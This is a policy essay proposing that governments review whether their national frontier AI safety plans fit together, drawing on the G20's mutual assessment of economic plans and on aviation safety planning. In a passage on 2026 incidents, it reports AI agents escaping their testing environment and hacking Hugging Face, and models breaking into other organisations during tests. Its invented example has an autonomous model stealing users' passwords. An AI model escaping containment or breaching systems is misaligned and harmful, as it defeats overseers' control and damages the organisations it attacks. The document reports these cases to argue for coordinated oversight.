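# Reviewing whether national AI safety plans are compatible, using shared indicators

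## What a mutual-compatibility review is

A mutual-compatibility review examines several governments' plans side by side to find out whether they work together, not just individually. The plans here concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems developers build on them. Governments already review one another's policies on the economy, climate, energy, health and finance, and some of these reviews check how the plans fit together. The G20, a forum of large economies, did this for its members' economic plans. No such review appears to exist for frontier AI safety.

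An invented case shows what can go wrong without a mutual-compatibility review. Country A is home to a company that develops a frontier model. A's plan requires the company to report a serious incident to the national regulator within 15 days, and the regulator then has 30 days to investigate before it informs foreign governments. Country B has no such company, but its banks and hospitals run on A's model. B's plan funds an emergency team that can cut off an affected service within a day of a warning. The model, working as an autonomous agent, starts to steal passwords from its users' systems, and within a week most of B's banks have intruders in their networks. A's warning may reach B as late as day 45, in which case B's team would act on day 46, more than five weeks after the banks were breached.

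Both plans are sound on their own. An expert who read only A's plan would find a legal duty to report and a careful investigation, and one who read only B's would find a very quick response team. The problem arises when the plans have to work together, and a small change would fix it. If A sends B a preliminary notice within two days of the incident, B's team can act on day 3, and A can still carry out its full investigation.

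### The terms, applied to the case

A national AI safety plan is what a government has said it will do about frontier AI risk, whether in one document or across laws, strategies and agency mandates. A set of such plans is mutually compatible if all of them can be carried out together and none defeats the purpose of another. If country A required companies to hand over a model's activity logs from every country where it runs, and country B forbade companies to send such logs abroad, the plans would fail the first condition because a company active in both countries could not obey both rules. The incident case fails the second condition because A's timetable makes B's emergency team useless, even though everyone can comply with both plans.

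Aggregate adequacy, which is separate from compatibility, means that the plans would together reach the common goal if governments carried out all of them. Suppose the goal is for every affected country to hear of a serious incident within a week. A and B are compatible after the repair, but if country C also has a frontier developer and no reporting duty, the plans together still fall short of the goal. Plans can also be compatible because they contain so little, as when twenty governments each promise only to encourage good practice.

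To find the delay, reviewers need a shared indicator, which is a fact or quantity that every country under review defines and records in the same way. Here it could be the number of days between when a developer first learns of an incident and when foreign governments receive notice. If A counts from when its regulator confirms the incident and B counts from when the developer first notices it, the two figures can't be compared. A reference value is the level of an indicator at which reviewers look more closely or judge a plan insufficient. Seven days would work in the invented case, because the damage takes a week.

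Readiness means the laws, bodies and procedures that a country has in place, and effectiveness means whether they produce the intended result. For example, a law requiring notice of an incident within two days is part of a country's readiness, but the country can't show that the law is effective until an incident has happened and the notice has arrived on time.

A recent US-China agreement shows the gap between the two. In September 2026 the countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An analysis in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, points out that neither government may have anything to send through it. No US federal law requires developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, though some states have such laws. China's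 government has wide powers over its technology companies, but it divides oversight of AI among several agencies, and many of the top technical experts work in institutes that can't demand access to the companies' best models. A reviewer who recorded only that the channel exists would give both countries the top score despite these problems.

### Rankings, audits and treaties

A mutual-compatibility review checks whether countries' AI safety plans work together. People could easily mistake it for a ranking, which scores each country and puts the scores in order. A and B could easily share first place in a ranking whether or not their plans were compatible. Delo reports that the main US agency for testing AI models has a yearly budget of $15 million and Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million, and that US developers released 59 notable models in 2025 while British developers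 released one. Britain would rank far ahead on testing money per model, but that would not show whether the British institute can examine American models in time for its findings to be useful, which a compatibility review would check.

An audit checks whether one country follows an existing rule. In the invented case, an auditor would find nothing wrong, because A and B each meet their own deadlines and no rule covers the sum of the two. Compatibility reviewers also check whether a government has done what its plan promised, as an auditor would, but they mainly examine how the plans fit together. They may find a problem even when no country has broken a rule.

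A treaty with inspections goes further than a mutual-compatibility review because it places binding obligations on states and gives inspectors a right of access to check whether states meet them. A review can start from plans that governments wrote for their own reasons and end in a recommendation that a government is free to ignore, so it is easier to begin but much weaker. It cannot stop a state that intends to cheat, and where a plan rests on facts that only an inspector could check, the reviewers have to accept the government's account or leave the question unresolved.

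### Why governments might want one, and why they might refuse

Frontier models and their failures cross borders. The signatories of the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 wrote that such models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, had argued in September that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports his remark and the events that had alarmed governments that summer. OpenAI said in July that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their models had broken into other organisations during tests. A government whose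 hospitals or ministries depend on a foreign model has a direct interest in what the developer's home country requires.

Restrictions can also push activity elsewhere. If one country demands months of testing before release, a developer may release first in another, or users may turn to a foreign model that reached the market sooner. This prediction is stronger for limits on releases than for limits on large data centres, because a company can change where it launches a model in a day but can't move a data centre that quickly. Delo reports that Chinese officials have visited the country's laboratories to discuss a possible limit on the release of their most advanced models. If only one country limited releases, other countries' models would face less competition, and a government that foresees this has a reason not to act alone. A review could let each government see whether others are preparing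 a matching step.

The obvious reason for a government to refuse a review is sovereignty, since a review puts domestic policy in front of foreign officials. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment after the Paris meeting but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Plans can differ a good deal and still be compatible. A and B don't need a common law, only a notice that arrives in time. But where the difference is itself the problem, as with the log rules above, one government has to give way. Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, took the other side on 1 December when she rejected the idea that AI safety concerns some regions of the world but not Europe, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*.

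Secrecy may be harder to overcome. Tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid produce results that would help an attacker. They also reveal what a state's own experts can and can't do. The Paris signatories promise to publish only the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations, so reviewers who work from published material would have the least information about governments' main worries.

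Competition also makes a review harder, because a government that believes it is behind will be reluctant to show others where its plan slows its own companies down. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes a turn from shared safety work towards innovation, sovereignty and technological rivalry. Even the names of institutes reflect this turn. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its US counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The incidents of 2026 brought safety back to summit agendas but did not end the rivalry. In September, Donald Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). In December, at the same meeting where EU ministers called for an international safety agreement,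 Germany's digital minister said that Europe has to catch up with the leaders in advanced models (UA.News, *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*).

Some critics want governments to spend the time on enforcement instead. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement takes years to negotiate, while the EU and the US could already hold developers to existing European legislation and to laws against hacking. His objection applies more to a treaty than to a review, which can begin with the plans as they are. It still partly applies to a review, because a government can cite one in progress as a reason to delay a decision.

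### Where things stand in December 2026

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. They call on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, the levels of ability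 at which a developer or government has said it will act.

The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Spain, Australia, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The Jakarta Post noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them. The Call is not binding. It sets up no agency or compulsory testing regime and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

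Seven weeks later Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought together about fifty participants, many by video link, including heads of government, company executives, researchers and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The result was the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. In it, governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with results published in a standard format in a public repository. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training. The signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents the same way, sharing timely information about them, and exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. The French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable and no sanctions,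 according to Libnanews.

The list of signatories grew within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's version of 10 November adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also lists "verification" among the areas in which the participants saw consensus, though no commitment in the text explains what that would involve. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not, BetaKit reported, although Bessent attended the meeting. In all, 24 countries and the European Commission have signed at least one of the two texts, but the US and China, which lead in frontier AI, have signed neither.

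Neither text sets up a review of national plans. The signatories agreed to compare models and incidents, which is a real step because comparable test results and a common classification of incidents could later serve as shared indicators. But nobody has the task of collecting governments' plans, comparing them and asking a government to change its plan. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, on which the Declaration relies for comparability, does not have this task either. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the Network's work as building common methods for measuring what advanced AI can do.

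Other 2026 proposals also concern models or incidents. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body to which laboratories would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Bessent said in November that the new US–China dialogue would include prompt warnings of serious incidents and an exchange of best practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. On 1 December Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, called for an international agreement on the safe development of AI, according to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*. Newsbomb adds that Hungary wants the law to require independent evaluators inside the laboratories. Britain intends to make AI a leading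 priority of its 2027 presidency of the G20, which once compared economic plans, but its stated aim is international standards. No proposal to review national plans had come to light by the start of December.

In a mutual-compatibility review, reviewers would have to put the national plans into a common format, choose indicators, and check whether the scores reflect what happens in practice. They would then test whether the plans are compatible and add up what they would achieve. Finally, they would need to question the governments and return later to see what has changed.

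## The G20's mutual assessment of economic plans, from submission to follow-up

The G20's Mutual Assessment Process took members' economic plans through most of these steps and is the closest precedent for a review of AI safety plans. Finance ministers and central bank governors had met as the G20 since 1999. Heads of government joined in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the financial crisis spread around the world. They launched the process at their Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, where they set a common goal of "strong, sustainable, and balanced growth" and agreed to assess together whether their policies would reach it.

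The hard part was balancing demand between countries. A country's current account is roughly what it earns abroad, from exports and investments, minus what it pays abroad. Before the crisis, the United States and Britain ran deficits, while China, Germany and Japan ran surpluses. After the crisis, the deficit countries needed to save more. Unless other countries bought more, the world as a whole would buy less and the recovery would stall. No government could tell from its own plan whether the others would buy more.

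The leaders asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and monitors its members' economies, to do the analysis. Its staff were to examine both "how the G-20's respective national and regional policy frameworks fit together" and whether the policies would collectively put the world economy on a more sustainable and balanced path.

### What each government submitted

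Finance ministers and central bank governors agreed on the procedure at St Andrews, Scotland, in November 2009, and the IMF's *The G-20 Mutual Assessment Process and the Role of the Fund* (2009) describes it. Each member was to fill in the same template with its main policy commitments and its forecasts of key economic figures, for the next three to five years if possible. Members were to send the completed template to the IMF and to one another by the end of January 2010. IMF staff then had two weeks in February to question governments before writing reports for the finance ministers in April and the leaders' summits in June and November.

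The IMF treated its work on the assessment as technical advice, which a government requests and either side can decline. Its founding treaty also makes it responsible for overseeing the international monetary system, and under that power it could have required governments to take part and supply information. But it would then have had to start, design and control the process itself, and the G20 intended to keep control. Governments therefore supplied their plans voluntarily, and the IMF had no right to demand what they left out. Staff tentatively estimated that the first year would take fewer than ten extra full-time employees.

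### How the IMF tested the plans

IMF staff had to find inconsistent assumptions in the submissions, analyse whether the submissions were compatible, estimate their combined effect on the world economy, and identify what further commitments members would need to make to reach their goal. They first reviewed each submission separately. The staff responsible for a country looked for gaps and contradictions, compared the figures with the IMF's latest forecast, and pointed out problems to the government, which could revise its plan or its forecasts.

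Staff then planned to build two scenarios for the world economy. For the "raw scenario" they would add up the submissions. For the "base case" they would keep each government's policies but correct forecasts that rested on different assumptions about, for example, oil prices, interest rates or foreign demand. If an oil importer budgets for a price of $60 a barrel and an oil exporter budgets for $100, both budgets may balance on paper, but at least one is based on the wrong price.

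Staff corrected the current accounts using the fact that every export is another country's import, so surpluses and deficits must cancel out worldwide. In an invented example where forecasts ignore this, countries X, Y and Z trade only with one another, and each now exports 100 and imports 100. All three governments plan to cut public spending, and each expects higher exports to replace part of the lost demand.

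| | Exports | Imports | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country now | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Each country's forecast for next year | 110 | 104 | +6 |
| The three forecasts added up | 330 | 312 | +18 |
| X and Y after Z changes its plan, each | 110 | 104 | +6 |
| Z after it changes its plan | 104 | 116 | −12 |

Each forecast is plausible on its own, because a single country can easily raise its exports faster than its imports. Together, however, the three expect to sell 330 and buy 312, so 18 of the exports have no buyer. If imports total 312, the countries can export only 104 each on average, and the expected surplus of 6 disappears. Suppose each country's output is 500 and its government forecasts growth of 10, or 2%, with 6 of that coming from the trade surplus. Without the surplus, growth would be 4, or 0.8%. Tax revenue would also fall short, and all three governments could miss their budget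 targets even though each had done everything it promised.

The adding-up check shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. To go further, reviewers need a model of how the economies affect one another, or a government that is willing to change its plan. In the last two rows of the table, Z decides to spend more at home and lets its imports rise to 116. X and Y can then export as much as they forecast, and total exports and total imports both equal 324. Plans for frontier AI contain no quantity that has to add up in this way, so their reviewers would need a different test.

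The IMF's *A Problem Shared Is a Problem Halved* (2010) describes the first round, in which all members supplied their information. Because the process belonged to the G20, IMF staff took every plan at face value in the base case and did not judge whether it was feasible, well timed or likely to work. They therefore tested whether the governments' promises were compatible, a weaker test than whether the policies would be compatible in practice.

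In the combined forecasts, growth was strong and spread across the G20, and unemployment fell but stayed high for several years. But countries that had run large deficits before the crisis expected little help from exports, and countries with large surpluses expected little growth in demand at home. Governments could have carried out all their plans and still made only modest progress on the trade imbalances they had pledged to reduce. The budget forecasts also depended on the growth forecasts. If the large advanced economies grew more slowly than they expected, their public finances could deteriorate badly enough to cause another crisis.

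### The Toronto scenarios

The G20 then asked IMF staff what its members could achieve by changing their plans together. For the Toronto summit of June 2010 staff simulated an "upside" scenario and built it up in three layers:

- Large advanced economies would cut their budget deficits further than they already planned, from 2011, with measures that did as little harm to growth as possible.
- Emerging economies with large trade surpluses would encourage spending at home, to replace the demand that the advanced economies were withdrawing.
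- Members, and the advanced economies in particular, would reform their labour and product markets to reduce unemployment and raise output.

The layers let staff see how each group's policies would affect the others. If the advanced economies cut their deficits alone, growth would slow for a year or two, and the export-dependent economies of emerging Asia would suffer lasting damage. If the surplus countries raised their domestic demand at the same time, every member would gain, and the gains would be largest with all three layers in place. The IMF estimated that world output would then be about 2.5% higher over the medium term. The leaders' declaration, reprinted in Global News' *Full text*, gives the gain as almost $4 trillion, with tens of millions more jobs.

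Staff also simulated a "downside" scenario, in which growth was weaker than expected or investors lost confidence in government debt. That scenario would eliminate about 30 million jobs, and the IMF put the difference between good and bad policy at 60 million. These model estimates compare two hypothetical futures. They gave the leaders a reason to act together but were not evidence that they would.

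At Toronto the leaders concluded that they could "do much better". The advanced economies promised to at least halve their budget deficits by 2013 and to stabilise or reduce their debt as a share of output by 2016. Japan, whose debt was exceptionally high, had its own plan. Members submitted revised plans for the Seoul summit in November. In the IMF's *G-20 Mutual Assessment Process* (2010), staff judged that deficits were broadly on track for the Toronto targets but that most governments had not named specific measures for their structural reforms. The surplus countries had not adequately explained how they would raise demand at home. The most precise promises therefore concerned deficit cuts, the only part of the plans that would slow growth if carried out without the others.

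Some of the revised submissions were also incomplete, and staff filled the gaps with their own projections. The advanced economies expected their output per person in 2014 to be 3.6% below the pre-crisis trend, while IMF staff expected it to be nearly 7% below. Members had lowered their growth forecasts since April but had also lowered their unemployment forecasts, without adequately explaining why. Among the advanced economies with trade deficits, current account deficits were projected to nearly double between 2009 and 2014. For this round, staff estimated that joint action could raise world output by about 2%, or more than $1 trillion, by 2014 and create 25 million jobs. Staff used a different baseline and reform schedule from those behind the Toronto estimates, so the lower figures do not mean that governments had already achieved part of the Toronto gain.

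### Choosing seven countries for a closer look

At Seoul the leaders agreed to look more closely at members with large and persistent imbalances. For that they needed a rule about what counted as large, and they called it the indicative guidelines. Finance ministers agreed on the indicators in Paris in February 2011 after much debate and on the method in Washington in April, according to vLex's *G-20 Moves Forward to Tackle Global Imbalances*. The indicators covered three areas:

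- public finances, measured by government debt and budget deficits
- private finances, measured by private saving and private debt
- the external position, measured by the trade balance and by net investment income and transfers

The ministers adopted four ways of calculating a reference value for each indicator, rather than agreeing on a single value. *G-20 MAP Indicative Guidelines* (Stavrev, 2012) describes them. The structural approach used economic theory to estimate what would be normal for a country in its circumstances. For government debt it used 60% of output, and for the budget it used the balance that would bring debt to that level by 2030. The time-series approach compared a country with its own past, the cross-section approach compared it with the average of countries at a similar stage of development, and the quartile approach compared it with the median of the whole G20.

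The threshold distance from the reference value also depended on the approach. Under the structural and time-series approaches, IMF staff measured the distance against how much the indicator usually varied over time. Under the cross-section approach they used the spread among similar countries, and under the quartile approach they used the range of the middle half of the G20. Staff preferred the structural approach because it took account of national circumstances and because its external norms were consistent across countries. The statistical approaches were cruder but did not depend on a disputed economic model, and staff used them as a check.

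A country could look very different under each approach. One that has run a current account deficit of 4% of output for fifteen years, for example, would look normal compared with its own past. If the structural approach gives a norm of 1%, the same deficit is three percentage points too large. If similar countries average 3%, the gap is only one point, which may be within their usual spread. A government that could choose its own approach would choose the one that made its figures look normal.

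The selection rule reduced this problem by requiring agreement between approaches. For each indicator, staff averaged the IMF's projections for 2013 to 2015 and classed the gap from the reference value as small, moderate or large. A member qualified under an approach if it had large imbalances in at least two of the three areas. Moderate imbalances were enough if the member accounted for more than 5% of the G20's output, because its problems were more likely to spread to others. Staff then selected the members that qualified under at least two of the four approaches, according to the IMF's *G-20 Mutual Assessment Process* (2011). High public debt counted against a country, but low debt did not, because one country's sound budget does not cause a weak one elsewhere.

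Seven countries met the test, and all of them were in the group with the stricter rule.

| Country | Private finances | Public finances | External position |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | High saving | | Surplus |
| France | | High debt | Deficit |
| Germany | | High debt | Surplus |
| India | High saving | Deficits | |
| Japan | High saving | High debt | |
| United Kingdom | Low saving | High debt | |
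| United States | | Deficit | Deficit |

The choice of approach affected which economies came up for selection. The IMF's comparison of the four approaches also includes Italy, Turkey and the euro area, none of which is among the final seven. How economic size was measured seems to have mattered too. The IMF's comparison converts national output at market exchange rates, while Stavrev shows one that adjusts for differences in price levels and also includes Spain and South Africa. A different rule for combining the approaches could have produced a different final list.

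Selection meant only that staff would study the country. The G20 had agreed that the reference values were not policy targets, and staff warned that an imbalance is not bad in itself. A country with an ageing population may sensibly save now and spend later, when it has fewer workers. But staff traced China's high saving partly to a weak social safety net and an undervalued currency. They attributed much of the low saving in Britain and the United States to poor financial regulation before the crisis, which had encouraged a boom in credit and house prices.

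These studies also showed how the plans depended on each other. China had used its surpluses to buy large reserves of foreign assets, which helped the United States finance its deficits cheaply. If the United States and other advanced economies now borrowed less, China and other surplus countries would have to spend more for world demand to hold up. Staff suspected that many governments had left such links out of their forecasts, either because they had not fully counted the effects of other members' plans or because they doubted those plans would work.

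The governments' 2011 forecasts were also too optimistic when the leaders received the analysis. Governments had sent them in May, and by the time the leaders met at Cannes in November, the euro area's debt crisis had worsened and growth in the advanced economies had slowed sharply.

### The accountability assessment of 2012

At its summit in Los Cabos, Mexico, in June 2012, the G20 adopted a framework for checking whether members had kept their promises and carried out the first assessment there. The IMF's *Enhanced Accountability Assessments* contains the staff's findings. Staff used their own projections, based on the policies they thought governments would probably follow, instead of accepting the official plans as they had before.

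Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and the euro area as a whole were on course to halve their deficits by 2013. Britain, Spain and the United States were not, though staff considered most of the misses small compared with the effort already made. Most countries also seemed able to stabilise their debt by 2016, with Spain and the United States as the exceptions. These were forecasts, since the first deadline was still a year away.

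Several results depended on how staff had defined the target. They compared a country's projected deficit for 2013 with its actual deficit in 2010, rather than with the 2010 deficit that governments had expected when they made the promise. They also allowed a margin of half a percent of output, about the size of their usual forecasting error. The US government understood its promise to cover only federal borrowing. By that definition, the United States would just meet the debt target in 2016, after which federal debt would start to rise again, but it would miss the target if state and local governments were included. Such details of a shared indicator have to be settled before anyone knows which countries each choice will favor.

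Japan was exempt from the Toronto targets. It was on track to meet its own goal of halving its deficit before interest payments by 2015, but only if its parliament agreed to raise the consumption tax from 5% to 10%.

The assessment also found a conflict between two of the G20's promises. At Cannes, members had agreed that in a downturn they would let tax revenue fall and spending on benefits rise without immediate cuts elsewhere. That was sensible when growth was weak, but it made the Toronto deficit targets harder to reach, and staff named it as part of the reason some countries would miss them. Leaders had made the two promises seventeen months apart and in different economic conditions, which is a reason to check new commitments against old ones as well as against other countries' plans.

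By then, governments had acted on some of the other recommendations. Large emerging economies with surpluses had made some progress towards more flexible exchange rates and were adding to their foreign reserves more slowly. The IMF still wanted the United States and Japan to adopt credible plans for reducing their debt, and China to remove the policies that kept saving high. In its main report that year, the IMF estimated that fuller joint action could raise world output by about 2.5% within five years, the same as the Toronto estimate. The baseline had again changed between the two estimates, but two years into the process, staff still saw most of the possible benefit ahead.

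### From compatibility to growth targets

The G20 gradually paid more attention to members' progress on growth. At Brisbane in November 2014, members adopted national growth strategies meant to raise their combined output by 2018 to more than 2% above the level the IMF had projected in October 2013. According to the IMF's September 2015 factsheet, *The G20 Mutual Assessment Process (MAP)*, staff continued to report on large imbalances every two years. But Turkey, which chaired the G20 in 2015, made the growth strategies a priority and asked the IMF to help assess progress towards the 2% target. A first report on whether members were keeping their commitments was due at the Antalya summit that November.

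A single growth target is easier to explain than a set of current account norms, and members can adopt it without accepting that their surpluses or deficits are a problem for the others. But it tests less, because members could reach 2% together while some of them grew by selling more to the rest, which would widen the imbalances that the leaders had set out to reduce at Pittsburgh. The target measures only whether the members' plans together are enough to meet one goal, so their compatibility has to be assessed in other parts of the process.

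### Whether it made a difference

Angeloni and Pisani-Ferry (2012), in *The G20*, judged the group's results in 2010 and 2011 disappointing. They were assessing all of the G20's work, including the mutual assessment, and acknowledged that its technical work had progressed more than outsiders could see. They considered the G20 an inefficient forum, but their main concern was that its members had no common view of what was wrong with the world economy. This matters for a compatibility review because reviewers can establish that one country's surplus and another's deficit are linked, but if the governments disagree about the cause, each can conclude that the other should change.

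Other economists doubted that governments should coordinate their economic policies. In the research that Angeloni and Pisani-Ferry survey, models from the 1970s and 1980s mostly found small gains, because countries traded less and little capital moved between them. Jeffrey Frankel and Katharine Rockett added in 1988 that governments do not know how the world economy really works, so even these small gains might not appear. In two cases that supported the sceptics, governments made their plans fit together around a mistaken view of the problem. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the large economies agreed to stimulate demand together, but the oil shock of 1979 then made inflation the bigger danger. This left Germany, which had given in to American pressure, in a difficult position. In the late 1980s, Japan directed its monetary policy at an agreed exchange rate while a bubble grew in its housing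 and stock markets.

Angeloni and Pisani-Ferry thought the old estimates had become less relevant because economies were far more closely connected. Faruqee and Srinivasan (2013), in *The G-20 mutual assessment process*, base their defence on the same point: one country's policies affect others, so governments that ignore those effects will choose worse policies. Their argument has some support in the Toronto simulations, where deficit cuts made only by the advanced economies did lasting harm to emerging Asia. But Faruqee and Srinivasan led the IMF team that produced the analysis, and a simulation can't rule out an error in its own model. The crisis is better evidence for their premise, because a failure in the American financial system reached Europe within days, whatever European governments had planned.

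The evidence that the process changed policy is much weaker. *IMF Leadership and Coordination Roles in the Response to the Global Financial and Economic Crisis* (Bernes, 2014) drew on interviews with officials from 22 countries, 16 of them G20 members. The officials were positive about the IMF's analytical support, which the G20 needed because it has no secretariat of its own. The IMF's executive directors, who represent its member countries, were divided at first, and some feared that the work would take up too much staff time. By June 2011 most believed it had given IMF advice more influence with governments, according to the IMF's *Public Information Notice (PIN) No. 11/72* (2011). These are the opinions of people who took part in the process or supervised it. The IMF's *Review of the Fund's Involvement in the G-20 Mutual Assessment Process* (2011) covers only the Fund's own role and expressly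 excludes the process itself.

The falling deficits also do not show that the G20 influenced policy, because governments might have cut just as much without it. Several had announced or brought forward budget cuts in 2010 because investors were losing confidence in their debt, and euro-area governments also had deficit targets under the EU's separate system of economic surveillance. The recommendations that surplus countries spend more at home are a better test of the G20's influence, because markets were not forcing those countries to act. Staff reported limited progress on these recommendations in 2010 and again in 2011, and in 2012 they were still asking China to save less.

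## Getting national AI safety plans into a common form

G20 members could fill in the IMF's template because finance ministries already recorded debt, deficits and trade in much the same way. Governments have no common way of keeping records on frontier AI, and few have put their commitments into a single document called a safety plan. Before comparing plans, reviewers have to decide which laws, orders and promises make up each country's plan and which are binding.

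### What a reviewer would find in December 2026

| | Main documents | Responsible bodies | Binding | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House Accord on Super Intelligence; executive order of June 2026; California's frontier AI law | White House task force; testing centre in the Commerce Department; California authorities | California's law | The Accord; government checks before release |
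| China | Rules on generative AI services (2023); AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Cyberspace Administration and several ministries | Security assessment and registration of many public services | The Framework |
| European Union | AI Act (2024); Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | The European Commission's AI Office | Evaluation, security and incident reporting for the most capable models | The Code of Practice |
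| United Kingdom | AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025); ministers' statements | AI Security Institute | No law specific to frontier AI | Testing by agreement with developers |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025); AI Basic Plan (2025) | AI Strategy Headquarters; Japan AI Safety Institute | The government's duty to have a plan | Most of what companies do |

The American plan is the hardest to piece together. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the one-page AI Responsibility Accord. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, to have an internal team check those controls,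 and to bring in outside auditors. They have since told the White House that the teams and auditors will be in place by the end of the year and an independent committee will first meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

The Accord does not require notifying a regulator and sets no reporting deadlines, according to Delo. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October, is developing ways for the government to receive reports of hacking and other incidents, but it has no regulatory powers.

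The binding rules are in state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. But Congress could override part of the law. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would override some state laws on incident reporting and outside evaluation. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft as one of several competing proposals.

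A common form has to describe the models it covers, for instance by their abilities or the computing power used to train them, because governments may use the same name for different things or different names for the same thing. In the United States, Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The two terms have the same legal meaning for now, but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new definition, which only Congress could enact.

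China has binding rules, but the government wrote many of them to address other risks. The 2023 rules require a security assessment for public services that could influence public opinion, and the checks mainly concern what a chatbot may publish. The later Framework covers misuse for weapons and loss of human control, but it is only guidance. Delo names the Cyberspace Administration, two ministries and the National Development and Reform Commission among the bodies that share oversight. None of them specialises in AI safety, so a secretariat would not know which one should answer its questions.

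The EU's plan is easier to find because most of it is in one law. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them against attackers and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains in detail how companies can comply. But national security remains the responsibility of the member states, so a reviewer who read only EU law would miss, for example, what the French security services do about a dangerous model.

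Britain and Japan both have institutes that test AI models, but the institutes have little legal backing. The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but the AI Security Institute still needs developers' consent to access their models. Japan's AI Promotion Act created a headquarters chaired by the prime minister and required a national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. The Act lets the government investigate and advise companies but not fine them. Since the plan is largely about promoting AI, reviewers would have to pick out the parts that concern safety.

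Spending is also hard to compare. Delo's figures for the American and British testing budgets come from a commentary by the researchers Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin. Reviewers would need the budget documents, because a budget figure may or may not include computing power that another agency provides, and a government may announce several years' funding as one sum.

### National safety plans in aviation

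Civil aviation already has national safety plans in a common form. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, publishes a Global Aviation Safety Plan and revises it every three years. ICAO asks each state to write a national plan based on the global one, and its manual for governments includes a template. In the national plan, a government describes its aviation system and main safety risks, lists what it will do about them, and explains how it will measure progress.

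The global plan contains the common goals, each with targets and indicators. One goal in the 2020–2022 edition was to strengthen governments' oversight of aviation. The indicator was a state's score for "effective implementation", which ICAO calculates from the share of audit questions the state answers satisfactorily. The targets were 75% by 2022, 85% by 2026 and 95% by 2030.

National plans can still differ. A mountainous country may focus on stopping aircraft from flying into the ground, while one with crowded airports may focus more on runway collisions. Both use ICAO's names for these types of accident, so ICAO can add up the figures and see whether a risk is growing worldwide.

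Long before ICAO asked states for safety plans, they had agreed on what counts as an accident or a serious incident, and on many technical standards for aircraft. States have no comparable agreements for frontier AI. Aircraft also change slowly, so a three-year aviation plan will mostly concern aircraft that are already flying, while one for frontier AI would have to cover models that nobody has built yet.

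### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The closest equivalent in AI is a form for companies and other organisations. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of large democracies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, launched the first version of a questionnaire on how organisations carry out the code.

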